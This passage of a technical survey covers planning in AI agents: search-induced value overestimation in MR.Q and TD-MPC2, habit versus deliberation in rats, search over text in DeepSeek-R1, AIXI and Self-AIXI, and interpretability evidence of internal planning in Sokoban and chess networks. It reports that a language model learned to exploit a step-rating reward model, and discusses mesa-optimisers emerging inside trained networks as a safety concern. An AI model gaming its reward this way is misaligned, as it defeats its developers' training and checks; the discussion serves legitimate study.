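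A bad forward model cannot explain this, because MR.Q's prediction errors were smaller than TD-MPC2's in 13 of the 17 tasks where Chang and colleagues measured them. The effect of search nearly reversed in the five of those tasks that come from Gym, an older set of simulated robots. Search made TD-MPC2 worse in four of them and helped MR.Q in one.

The table shows average scores over larger sets of tasks, including HumanoidBench, which uses a humanoid robot with or without hands. A Gym score of 1 matches TD3, an older algorithm that doesn't search. The other scores are points divided by 1,000. MRS.Q is a version of MR.Q that Chang and colleagues modified so that search would help it.

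| Agent | Searches? | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On the Control Suite, MR.Q scored higher without search than TD-MPC2 did with it. The large gains from search within TD-MPC2 therefore mean that TD-MPC2 relies heavily on search, but a different program can do as well without it.

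### How search inflates value estimates

Both programs train their value function on recorded steps. If action a in state s brought reward r and led to state s′, they adjust Q so that

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The recording supplies a, r and s′, but the policy supplies the next action, π(s′). This causes trouble when search chooses the actions that the agent carries out:

1. Search picks an action, and the agent records what follows.
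2. To update the value of that action, the program needs the value of the policy's action in the next state. Search often chose something else there, so the recordings say little about the policy's action.
3. The value network has to guess. Because training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates, the policy tends to pick actions that the network overrates.
4. The update passes the excess on to the earlier state, and later updates carry it further back.
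5. At the next decision, search compares hundreds of sequences that end in such estimates. The winner is often one of the most overrated.

An agent that acts from its policy corrects many of these mistakes because it tries the overrated action and records the disappointing result, whereas an agent that searches may never try it. Searching for the next action in each update would remove the mismatch, but a typical update uses 256 recorded steps and would need 256 searches.

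Chang and colleagues checked this account by comparing value estimates with the rewards the agents later collected. Adding search to MR.Q increased overestimation in nearly every task, and the one task where search helped had the least overestimation. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but it overestimated strongly in the five tasks where search lowered its score.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

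MRS.Q trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates whenever it evaluates the policy's action, both in training and in search. Suppose ten actions are all worth 1, and each estimate is independently 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. With one value function, the highest estimate among the ten actions is 1.5 in all but one case in 1,024. With ten value functions, the lowest estimate for an action is too high only if all ten are, so the best-looking action has an estimate of 1.5 in only about 1% of cases.

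Real value functions are trained on the same data and share some errors, so the improvement is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent. But their estimates tend to be similar for actions that are common in the data and to differ for rare ones. Taking the minimum of the estimates therefore lowers the values mainly for rare actions, which makes the search avoid them.

Using ten value functions instead of two helps most where overestimation was worst. With only two, MRS.Q's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Going from ten to twenty made little difference. Chang and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller on the Control Suite because its rewards change smoothly and its trials never end early.

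Even with this remedy, search clearly helps only on HumanoidBench. MRS.Q scores slightly below plain MR.Q on the Control Suite, and their margins of error overlap on Gym. MRS.Q also differs from MR.Q in a few smaller ways, such as how it scales its compressed states, so search may not account for all of the gains. Overestimation also doesn't fully explain TD-MPC2's weaker performance on Gym. Using the minimum over ten value functions raised its score there by only 0.07, which leaves it far behind MR.Q.

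Another possible remedy is to train the policy to imitate the search, as AlphaZero does, so that the two choose similar actions. Three extensions of TD-MPC2 do roughly this. Chang and colleagues found that the search's choices change much faster during training than the policy's, which gives the policy a moving target. MRS.Q beat all three on Gym and HumanoidBench, but one of them, BMPC, had the best Control Suite score of any tested agent, 0.86, so imitation can work.

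### Dreamer and planning in the background

Unlike TD-MPC2, Dreamer uses simulated rollouts only to train its policy. Zhao (2025) calls this background planning in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The same policy chooses actions during training and afterwards, so Dreamer avoids the mismatch that search creates, although errors in its world model can still make the policy worse.

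*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (Goh, Yang and Luan, 2026) reports that on the Control Suite, DreamerV3 averaged 735 points and took 3.2 milliseconds per step, while TD-MPC2 averaged 820 points and took 27.3 milliseconds. In MyoSuite, where the agent moves simulated limbs by controlling their muscles, DreamerV3 succeeded in 14% of trials and TD-MPC2 in 40%.

These figures do not isolate the effect of search, because the two programs differ in many other ways. Without search, TD-MPC2 averaged only 560 points on the Control Suite, well below Dreamer. Search partly makes up for a weak policy there, since the policy never had to act alone during training. On two other sets of tasks, however, TD-MPC2's policy alone did better than Dreamer's.

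### Habits and deliberation

An agent can also decide case by case whether to search. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) traces the general rule to Russell and Wefald (1991). The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for computing, and an agent should compute only if that value is positive. Even an accurate search is therefore not worth running if it cannot change the agent's action. The rule is hard to apply because the agent has to estimate the improvement before it searches.

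Psychologists have studied a similar choice in animals for decades. They distinguish *habits*, which an animal carries out regardless of how much it currently values the outcome, from *goal-directed* behaviour, which depends on that value. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) modelled habits as stored action values and goal-directed behaviour as a tree search through a learned model.

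In the standard experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and fetch a food pellet. The experimenters then make the food unappealing to the rat, for instance by pairing it with illness, and return the rat to the lever. They deliver no food during this test, so the rat cannot learn from it that pressing has become pointless. A rat that looks ahead should foresee the unwanted food and press less, whereas a rat that relies on a stored value should press as before. Rats press less after moderate training, but after extensive training they press about as often as before.

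Brain damage can shift rats towards looking ahead or towards habit. Rats without the normal dopamine supply to one part of the striatum, deep in the brain, keep looking ahead even after extensive training. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex act from habit even after only moderate training. Evidently, the look-ahead and habit systems can each control behaviour without the other.

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain chooses between tree search and stored values by using whichever estimates an action's value with less uncertainty. Tree search learns faster, because one new observation affects every value computed from the model, but each step of search adds some error. Stored values take longer to learn, but can then be recalled quickly and exactly. The brain should therefore rely mostly on search early in training and shift to stored values, or habits, later.

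This rule ignores the time that search takes. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, put time at the centre. In their model, an animal deliberates about action a if

VPI(a) > R̄ · τ

Here τ is the time deliberation takes and R̄ is the average reward per unit of time, so the right side is the reward the animal gives up by pausing. The *value of perfect information*, VPI(a), is the average gain from learning the exact value of a. Learning it helps only if it changes the choice, either because a turns out better than the current favourite or because a is the favourite and turns out worse than the runner-up.

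Suppose a rat's stored value for the left lever is 5, while the right lever is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The rat prefers the left lever because the right one averages 4. Learning the right lever's true value would gain the rat 2 units of reward half the time and nothing otherwise, so its VPI is 1. If deliberation takes two seconds, it is worthwhile when the rat earns 0.3 units per second, because the rat gives up only 0.6 units, but not at 0.8 units per second, when it gives up 1.6. If more training narrows the right lever's value to between 3 and 4.5, the VPI falls to zero and the rat should act from habit, however low its reward rate.

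In a simulation of the lever experiment, the simulated animal stopped deliberating after about 100 rewarded trials. Spoiling the food after 40 trials changed its behaviour at once, but when the food was spoiled after 240 trials, it kept pressing the lever. Because no food arrived during the test, its average reward gradually fell. Pausing then meant giving up less reward, so it began to deliberate again.

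The model also explains why rats that can choose between two actions leading to equally good foods still change their behavior when one food is spoiled, even after extensive training. When two values are nearly equal, even a little uncertainty makes it unclear which is higher, so deliberation stays worthwhile. A weakness of the model is that it assumes deliberation returns exact values. The results with MR.Q show what can happen when an artificial agent relies that heavily on its search.

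People seem to combine habits and search within a single decision. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested whether people simulate a few steps and use stored values after that. For one simulated step, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q_habit(s′, a′)]

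where the sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over the next actions. TD-MPC2 scores its sequences in the same way, with three simulated steps instead of one.

Thirty students made two choices in a row, which led to one of four final places. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time. Only one of the four places held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved. What a person should do after finding the reward depends on how far they look ahead:

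| How the last trial reached the reward | Planning both steps | Planning one step, then stored values | Stored values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual result, then usual result | Repeat first choice | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Half the students had 2 seconds for each choice and half had 0.7 seconds. The first choices of both groups fitted a mixture of planning both steps and planning one step, and the hurried group leaned more towards planning one step. At the second choice, where only one step remained, stored values had a weight of 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other. This suggests that time pressure shortens the search. But the hurried group also did 500 trials instead of 350, and the extra practice may have strengthened its habits.

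Habits can also guide the search for actions that reach a new goal. The model in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* penalizes planned actions that differ from habitual ones, which keeps the search within a manageable range. Starting CEM from a policy's plan serves the same purpose.

### Searching only in unfamiliar states

Goh and colleagues built a simple rule for when to search into a program named Fast-TD-MPC. It keeps TD-MPC2's world model and search, and adds a small policy trained to imitate the actions that the search selects. The new policy takes about 0.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 26 for the search. To decide between them, the program measures how unusual the current compressed state z is:

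g(z) = (z − z̄)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average of the states that the small policy visited in earlier runs, and Σ describes how those states vary. When the state is a single number, g is the square of its distance from the average, measured in standard deviations. For example, if the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a state of 16 is 3 standard deviations away, so g is 9. The program searches when g exceeds a threshold. Computing g takes about 0.2 milliseconds.

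The table gives the average score and the time per step. With the threshold used, 90% of the states in a set of earlier runs count as familiar. The last column shows a program that searches at every fifth step, regardless of the state.

| Tasks | Search at every step | Small policy alone | Search in unfamiliar states | Search at every fifth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | 820, 27.3 ms | 623, 1.6 ms | 785, 6.5 ms | 743, 6.6 ms |
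| Meta-World | 84%, 26.9 ms | 87%, 2.5 ms | 85%, 12.2 ms | 85%, 7.3 ms |
| MyoSuite | 40%, 35.5 ms | 35%, 3.6 ms | 37%, 22.6 ms | 40%, 9.8 ms |
| ManiSkill2 | 65%, 45.9 ms | 19%, 10.7 ms | 32%, 16.0 ms | 38%, 17.6 ms |

On the Control Suite, the rule kept 96% of the full search's score in a quarter of the time, and it did better than the fixed schedule. On the other benchmarks, the fixed schedule was at least as good as the rule. In Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks, the small policy alone did as well as any combination, so search added nothing. In ManiSkill2, another set of manipulation tasks, search seems to matter a lot, but the margins of error are around 40 points or more.

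Searching less often saved far more time than sampling fewer sequences in each search. When Goh and colleagues cut the number of sampled sequences from 512 to 64, TD-MPC2's time per step on the Control Suite fell only from 27.3 to 26.9 milliseconds, because a GPU evaluates the sequences in parallel. The score also fell, from 820 to 639.

The rule proved most useful when Goh and colleagues disturbed the simulated robots with noise, sudden kicks, random forces and changes in gravity. On the Control Suite, the program searched on 45% of steps, up from 18%. It scored 586, close to the 616 of the full search and well above the 405 of the small policy alone.

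A state's unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to how much searching would help. A policy can be poor in states it visits often, and a world model may be unreliable in unfamiliar states. To address the first problem, Goh and colleagues tried a variant that counts a state as familiar only if the small policy earned at least as much reward there as the search usually did at that point in the task. In MyoSuite, this variant reached 39% in 15.7 milliseconds per step.

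### When the world does not wait

In most experiments the simulation stops while the agent thinks. Muppidi and colleagues let it continue, so that thinking costs whatever happens in the meantime. Their agent plays real-time versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake with an AlphaZero-style network and tree search. At each decision, a small additional network chooses a budget of one to four frames:

1. The search starts from the current state and runs 32 simulations per frame.
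2. Until the last frame of the budget, the policy network chooses the actions without search.
3. The search takes these actions into account, so it plans for the state that the game will have reached by the time it finishes.
4. In the last frame, the agent carries out the action that the search selected, and the small network chooses a new budget.

The small network learns from the game score alone, with no separate penalty for time spent searching. One evaluation of the network takes a tiny fraction of the time of a search, so deciding how long to search doesn't take as long as the search itself.

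Muppidi and colleagues also tested the board games Hex and Go, where the position stays the same while the player thinks but the player's limited time runs down. The table compares the learned budgets with the best fixed one. For these games, the score is the expected result per game against other ways of budgeting time.

| Game | Best fixed budget | Learned budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
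| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Hex with a clock | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Go with a clock | 0.51 | 0.59 |

In the first three games, every budget amounts to 32 simulations per frame, so the improvement comes from better timing, not more computation. In Tetris, the agent reacted at once when the board was nearly empty and mostly searched for two or four frames when it was crowded. In Pac-Man, it searched longest when the ghosts were far away. A nearby ghost makes the next move more important but also makes delay more dangerous, and the agent learned that the delay mattered more.

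The trained agents worked almost as well when the game ran on one GPU and the search on another, with real delays instead of simulated ones. But the search used the exact rules of each game. An agent with a learned world model would also have to predict correctly what happens while the search runs.

### Tree search over text

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. Its state is the text so far, and each token is an action. The forward model is exact and trivial, since the next state is the old text with the new token at the end. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, far more than Shannon's 10¹²⁰ chess games. It is also hard to tell whether an unfinished argument is going well.

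DeepSeek ran into both problems while developing R1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why the developers gave up tree search over tokens. The search space was exponentially larger than in chess, so they limited how far each node of the tree could expand, which could trap the model in answers that no small change would improve. The value function needed to guide each step of the search was also hard to train, so the AlphaZero loop, in which better values improve the search and a better search improves the values, never started.

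*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own account, reports similar trouble with a model that rated individual reasoning steps. It was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the language model learned to exploit the ratings. The paper adds that these failures do not prove such methods cannot work. DeepSeek instead had the language model write complete answers, checked the final results with simple rules, and trained the model to make successful answers more likely.

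Tree search works better when a computer can check every step. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes proofs in the formal language Lean rather than in ordinary prose, where a false step can look just like a true one. Each action is a line of proof, which Lean either rejects or accepts, returning exactly what remains to be proved, just as the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal and what position follows. AlphaProof still has to learn which unfinished proofs are promising, but Lean prevents it from building on an invalid step and confirms when a proof is complete.

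A designer can also shorten the tree by making each action longer. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search while training language models and treats 256 tokens as one step, so an answer of up to 16,384 tokens takes at most 64 steps. In tests with steps of 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer steps shortened the tree but left it with fewer branches, which made it less likely to contain a correct solution.

### Drawing many answers or training the model

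The simplest way to search over text is to have the model write many complete answers, without building a tree. A program then keeps the best answer or, if it has no way to judge them, the most common one. *DeepSeek-R1* shows how much choosing the most common answer helps on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The two smaller models in the table were trained on answers written by R1.

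| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024), not trained to reason at length | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| Small model with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 83.3% |
| Small model with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much stronger, but the pattern has a general explanation. Voting selects the answer the model gives most often. If 40% of the answers are right and no wrong answer exceeds 20%, the vote is almost always right. But it is almost always wrong when 10% are right and one wrong answer makes up 30%, even though a single answer would be right 10% of the time. Voting therefore did little for GPT-4o and a lot for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose 64 answers together beat a single answer from R1.

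Choosing the best answer instead of the most common one requires a judge. At least one of R1's 64 answers was right for 90.0% of the problems, so a perfect judge would have scored about three points higher than the vote. Such a judge exists during training for mathematics with known answers and programs with tests, but not for most questions that users ask.

Training changes which answers a model gives most often. R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model without long reasoning, started from the same base model. V3 solved 39.2% of the AIME problems with one answer, about half as many as R1. If training succeeds, each later question needs one answer instead of 64, and the break-even rule from robot control applies. Suppose that training takes as much compute as writing 20 million answers. It then saves compute overall after about 317,000 questions, since each question needs 63 fewer answers.

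The trained model still reasons at length before it answers. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Voting over 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its result, even though they total about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 used. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that separate answers cannot build on each other, whereas in a long chain of reasoning the model can return to an earlier step and correct it. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of longer reasoning alone.

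R1 also learned, without a separate rule, to think longer about harder problems. It used fewer than 100 tokens for questions like 1 + 1, under 7,000 for the easier competition problems and over 18,000 for the hardest. So R1 still relied on computation when answering, even after training had taught it which lines of reasoning to try and when to continue. Sampling several answers improved the result further.

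Copying a stronger model can take less compute than learning by trial. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on its own attempts for more than 10,000 steps, and it solved 47.0% of the AIME problems. A model of the same size that imitated the answers of R1, a stronger model, solved 72.6%. However, training R1 also took compute, just as running a planner does before a policy can imitate it.

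### Language-model agents that choose when to plan

A language model can also act through tools, for example by running a program, opening a web page or sending an email. The next state then depends on more than the text. An agent can use the language model as a world model to predict what a page will show after a click, but the prediction may be wrong. Taking the action shows exactly what happens. That works for a program in a test environment, but not for deciding whether to send an email that can't be recalled.

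For such agents, a plan is often text that the model writes before acting. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) applies the value of computation to deciding when to write one. An agent should plan only if the expected improvement outweighs both the computation and the instability that frequent replanning causes. An agent that keeps changing plans may finish none of them, like the chess network that switched between winning moves without giving checkmate.

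Reasoning before each action had brought only marginal gains over answering immediately on BALROG, a collection of games for testing language-model agents. *Learning When to Plan* therefore trained agents to decide for themselves when to plan. They learned to write a plan, follow it for a while and replan only when necessary, and they did better than agents that never planned.

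## Does an agent that acts from a policy still plan?

An agent might still plan after its designer removes the separate program that compares possible futures. Its policy may be a network that carries out billions of operations between an observation and an action, and training could have turned some of them into a search. Theorists have asked whether an ideal agent needs to plan at all, and experimenters have looked for plans inside trained networks.

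### AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter around 2000. It does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each candidate environment ν starts with a weight that depends on the length of its shortest program, and every additional bit halves the weight. As the agent acts and observes, candidates that predicted the observations well gain weight. The combined prediction for the next observation e, after a history h and an action a, is

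ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose only two remain, with equal weights. In one of them a shove puts the cup on the mark 90% of the time, and in the other 10% of the time. After one successful shove the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the predicted chance for the next shove is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

AIXI takes the action with the highest value Q, where

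Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + γ · max Q(hae, a′)]

The sum runs over the possible observations, r is the reward that comes with each, and the maximum is over the next action a′. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out that AIXI plans through this alternation of sums and maximums. Because the maximum comes after the observation, AIXI's plans are contingent on what it observes, like the plan to push the cup and then look where it went.

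No program can carry out this rule. Computing ξ exactly requires knowing what every candidate program eventually outputs, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever output anything. Even if ξ were known, the number of histories to cover would still grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, proposed an agent that predicts its own later actions instead of optimising them. Self-AIXI keeps the mixture ξ over environments and adds a second mixture, ζ, over policies. The second mixture is a model of the agent itself. It gives more weight to policies that would have produced the actions the agent has taken so far. The value of an action becomes

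Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(e | h, a) · [r + γ · Σ ζ(a′ | hae) · Q(hae, a′)]

Self-AIXI differs from AIXI only in averaging over its predicted future actions instead of maximising over them. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, which optimises the current step on the assumption that it will behave as usual afterwards. This choice is at least as good as its usual behaviour, and the self-model then learns from it.

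The change matters because averages are much easier to estimate than maximums. With ten motor settings and a horizon of 30 steps, an agent could simulate 1,000 futures after each setting with 300,000 calls to a forward model. Maximising would involve 10³⁰ action sequences. Self-AIXI still simulates the future, but it compares only first actions. It remains incomputable because it needs ξ.

Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and the best value achievable under ξ shrinks to zero over time. In small experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI did better than one of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

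The proof depends on assumptions about the self-model, and without them the agent can settle on a worse policy. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.1, while a second gives nothing on the first press and 1 on every further press in a row. With γ = 0.9, pressing the first button forever is worth 1, and pressing the second forever is worth 9. Suppose also that the self-model assigns probability 1 to the agent pressing the first button from the next step onwards. Pressing the second button once and then the first forever is worth only 0.9, so the agent presses the first. Its behaviour confirms the prediction, and it never discovers the larger reward. AIXI has no self-model and would choose the second button. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs counterexamples of this type for Self-AIXI and for variants that optimise any fixed number of steps.

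Catt and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call "sensible off-policy". It concerns the gap between the best achievable value and the value of behaving as the self-model predicts. After an unusual action, this gap may be larger than after the agent's usual ones by at most a factor just below 1/γ. In the example, the gap is 8 after the first button and 9 after the second. The ratio is 1.125, which exceeds 1/γ (1.11), so the example violates the condition. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition fails only in exotic cases.

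Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call these assumptions unjustified and show that occasional random actions make the condition unnecessary. In the example, the agent will eventually press the second button at random. Pressing it again is then worth at least 1.9, while going back is worth 1, so the agent continues. The self-model learns that the agent keeps pressing the second button once it has started, which raises the value of starting. Kim and Lee prove that, with random exploration, Self-AIXI eventually comes within a small distance of the best possible value, and that this distance depends on how often it explores.

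Another assumption is that the self-model's candidates include the agent's actual policy, which is itself calculated from the self-model. The assumption fails if the candidates are all the computable policies, because Self-AIXI's policy is not computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) handles this circularity with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. The paper also suggests that Self-AIXI describes human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

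### Removing the environment model as well

Kim and Lee go further with an agent named AIQI, which predicts neither observations nor its own actions. It records its history and annotates it at intervals with the total reward that followed over the next H steps. It uses this record to predict that total for each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability it explores at random.

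| Agent | Predicts observations? | How it deals with its own later actions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes | Finds the best one for every possible history |
| Self-AIXI | Yes | Predicts them from its past behaviour |
| AIQI | No | Predicts only the total reward that will follow |

AIQI also comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value if its candidate predictors include the correct one. For AIQI to come within a tenth of the maximum with γ = 0.99, the proof uses totals over 917 steps and random exploration in at most one step in 10,000. The proof gives no limit on how long the learning takes.

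AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from a record of another agent's behaviour. It learns how much reward each action brought when that agent chose the later actions. If the agent was clumsy, AIQI undervalues actions that bring high reward only when skilled actions follow. AIXI learns how the environment works from the same record and can plan better actions to follow.

These results show that an agent can reach near-optimal behaviour without a separate planning step, at least with a perfect learner and unlimited time, but they do not rule out planning within the policy itself. Catt and colleagues remark that, with a large enough class of policies, Self-AIXI's self-model is powerful enough to represent policy evaluation and improvement internally. A predictor that learns to predict a planner's actions in new situations may have to do some planning itself.

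### Direct and amortised optimisers

Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the 2020 classification of iterative and amortised methods, later applied the same division to how safe and predictable an agent is. He called iterative agents, such as AIXI or a tree search, *direct optimisers*, and agents that only evaluate a learned function *amortised optimisers*. With unlimited computation, a direct optimiser finds the best possible action, while an amortised optimiser arrives at the most accurate summary of its training data, which may not contain a good solution.

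Millidge argued that amortised agents are easier to predict than direct optimisers. With more computing power, a direct optimiser can search deeper and find actions unlike any it has taken before. An amortised agent uses the extra power to fit its data more closely, so its behaviour should stay near what it learned in training. If the data contain little harmful behaviour, a better fit would make the agent safer, and the main danger would be that it generalises wrongly.

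The argument fails if training an amortised agent produces a direct optimiser inside it, called a *mesa-optimiser*. Millidge thought this was possible but difficult for current networks, because each evaluation passes through a fixed number of layers and lacks the loops and branches that tree search normally uses. He was unsure, and expected that new architectures could change this.

Critics disputed both claims. They replied that modelling a distribution is not harmless in itself, because any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution. If a powerful planner produced the data, an accurate model of the data behaves like the planner. In reinforcement learning, designers also use much of their additional computing power to collect more experience, and an agent that explores widely enough will add to its own data the solutions that a direct optimiser would have found. For example,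 each round of search gave AlphaGo Zero's network better moves to imitate, so it had no fixed body of past behaviour to stay close to.

Critics of the second claim replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser requires, and that feed-forward networks can compute a very large range of functions. Some thought language models' ability to imitate people who pursue goals hinted at internal search. Others thought a large stock of learned heuristics could produce the same behaviour.

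Search can also take place outside a single evaluation of a network. A language model can try out and correct steps in the text it writes, as R1 does. A programmer can also build a search around a network that proposes a few broad steps and predicts their results. One critic worried most about this combination because it leaves fewer options to search.

Abram Demski draws a related distinction between *selection* and *control*. A selection process can try out many candidates and compare them before anything depends on the choice, as a chess engine does with moves. A control process, such as a thermostat, has a single run and must respond well as it unfolds. Training selects among possible networks, and the trained network then controls a robot. Whether the network also selects among possible futures depends on its internal operations, so it can't be determined from either distinction.

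### Reading plans out of a Sokoban network

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that learned the game through trial and reward, without a forward model. Its memory is laid out like the puzzle, with a set of numbers for each square. The version used in later studies runs through its three layers three times before each action.

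Guez and colleagues concluded from DRC's behaviour that it plans. It played as well as agents with built-in search, and it solved more levels when it saw the starting position several times before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%. But extra time could also help a network for reasons other than planning.

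Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's internal numbers. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto a square, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, if ever. A probe that used only the network's 32 internal numbers for the square did far better than one that used the picture of the level, so the information came from the network's own computation.

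When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first predicted a short, blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. Over five thinking steps, the predicted routes came to match the agent's later moves more closely.

Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route and changed the network's internal numbers so that it would represent the long one. The table shows how often the agent then took the long route to solve the level. For comparison, the researchers also made changes of similar size in random directions.

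| Layer changed | Player's route | Player's route, random change | Box's route | Box's route, random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and made for the experiment. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a test on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent's action changed accordingly in 49% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82% when they counted a change as successful if at least one alternative direction worked without getting the box stuck.

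The network also uses extra steps to improve its plan before pushing a box. At the start of a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, despite a penalty of 0.1 points per step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan's accuracy improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments. When they let the network compute for six steps before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Training evidently favored circling because a few extra steps reduce the score less than a premature push does.

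### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network stores a value for each plan, and tentatively concluded that it does not search in this sense.

The follow-up by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reached a different view by examining the network's weights. Much of its memory consists of "path channels", each tied to one direction of movement. A high number on a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in that direction. Plans develop as follows:

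1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend each route by a square or so at a time, straight ahead where possible and round a corner otherwise.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for the same box, each weakens the other until the stronger one remains.

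Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels at each step reduced the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network had trained only on small boards, where routes are short, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

The weights in step 2 contain part of a forward model, because they encode which square a move leads to. However, the network does not simulate whole boards or add up rewards along each route. It usually settles on shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The process is more like water flowing through a maze than like AlphaZero's tree search, but the network still develops alternatives and discards the bad ones before the agent acts. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore describe it as an existing mesa-optimiser.

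That does not refute Millidge's point about fixed depth, because DRC is recurrent. It runs the same layers repeatedly and carries memory from one step to the next. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but chess is a stronger test.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero evaluates each position in one pass through a fixed number of layers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these were the most likely to require look-ahead. In a typical example, White gives up a knight, Black captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on another square.

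The network keeps separate internal numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers could test where it stores important information. Their method, *activation patching*, works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, for example with one pawn removed, in which the winning move no longer works.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position.
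4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

Replacing the numbers for the square where White's rook will land on the second move had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, the average drop was equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%, compared with a fall from 50% to about 37% for the most influential unrelated square. The choice of the first move therefore depends on information about a move that White cannot make yet.

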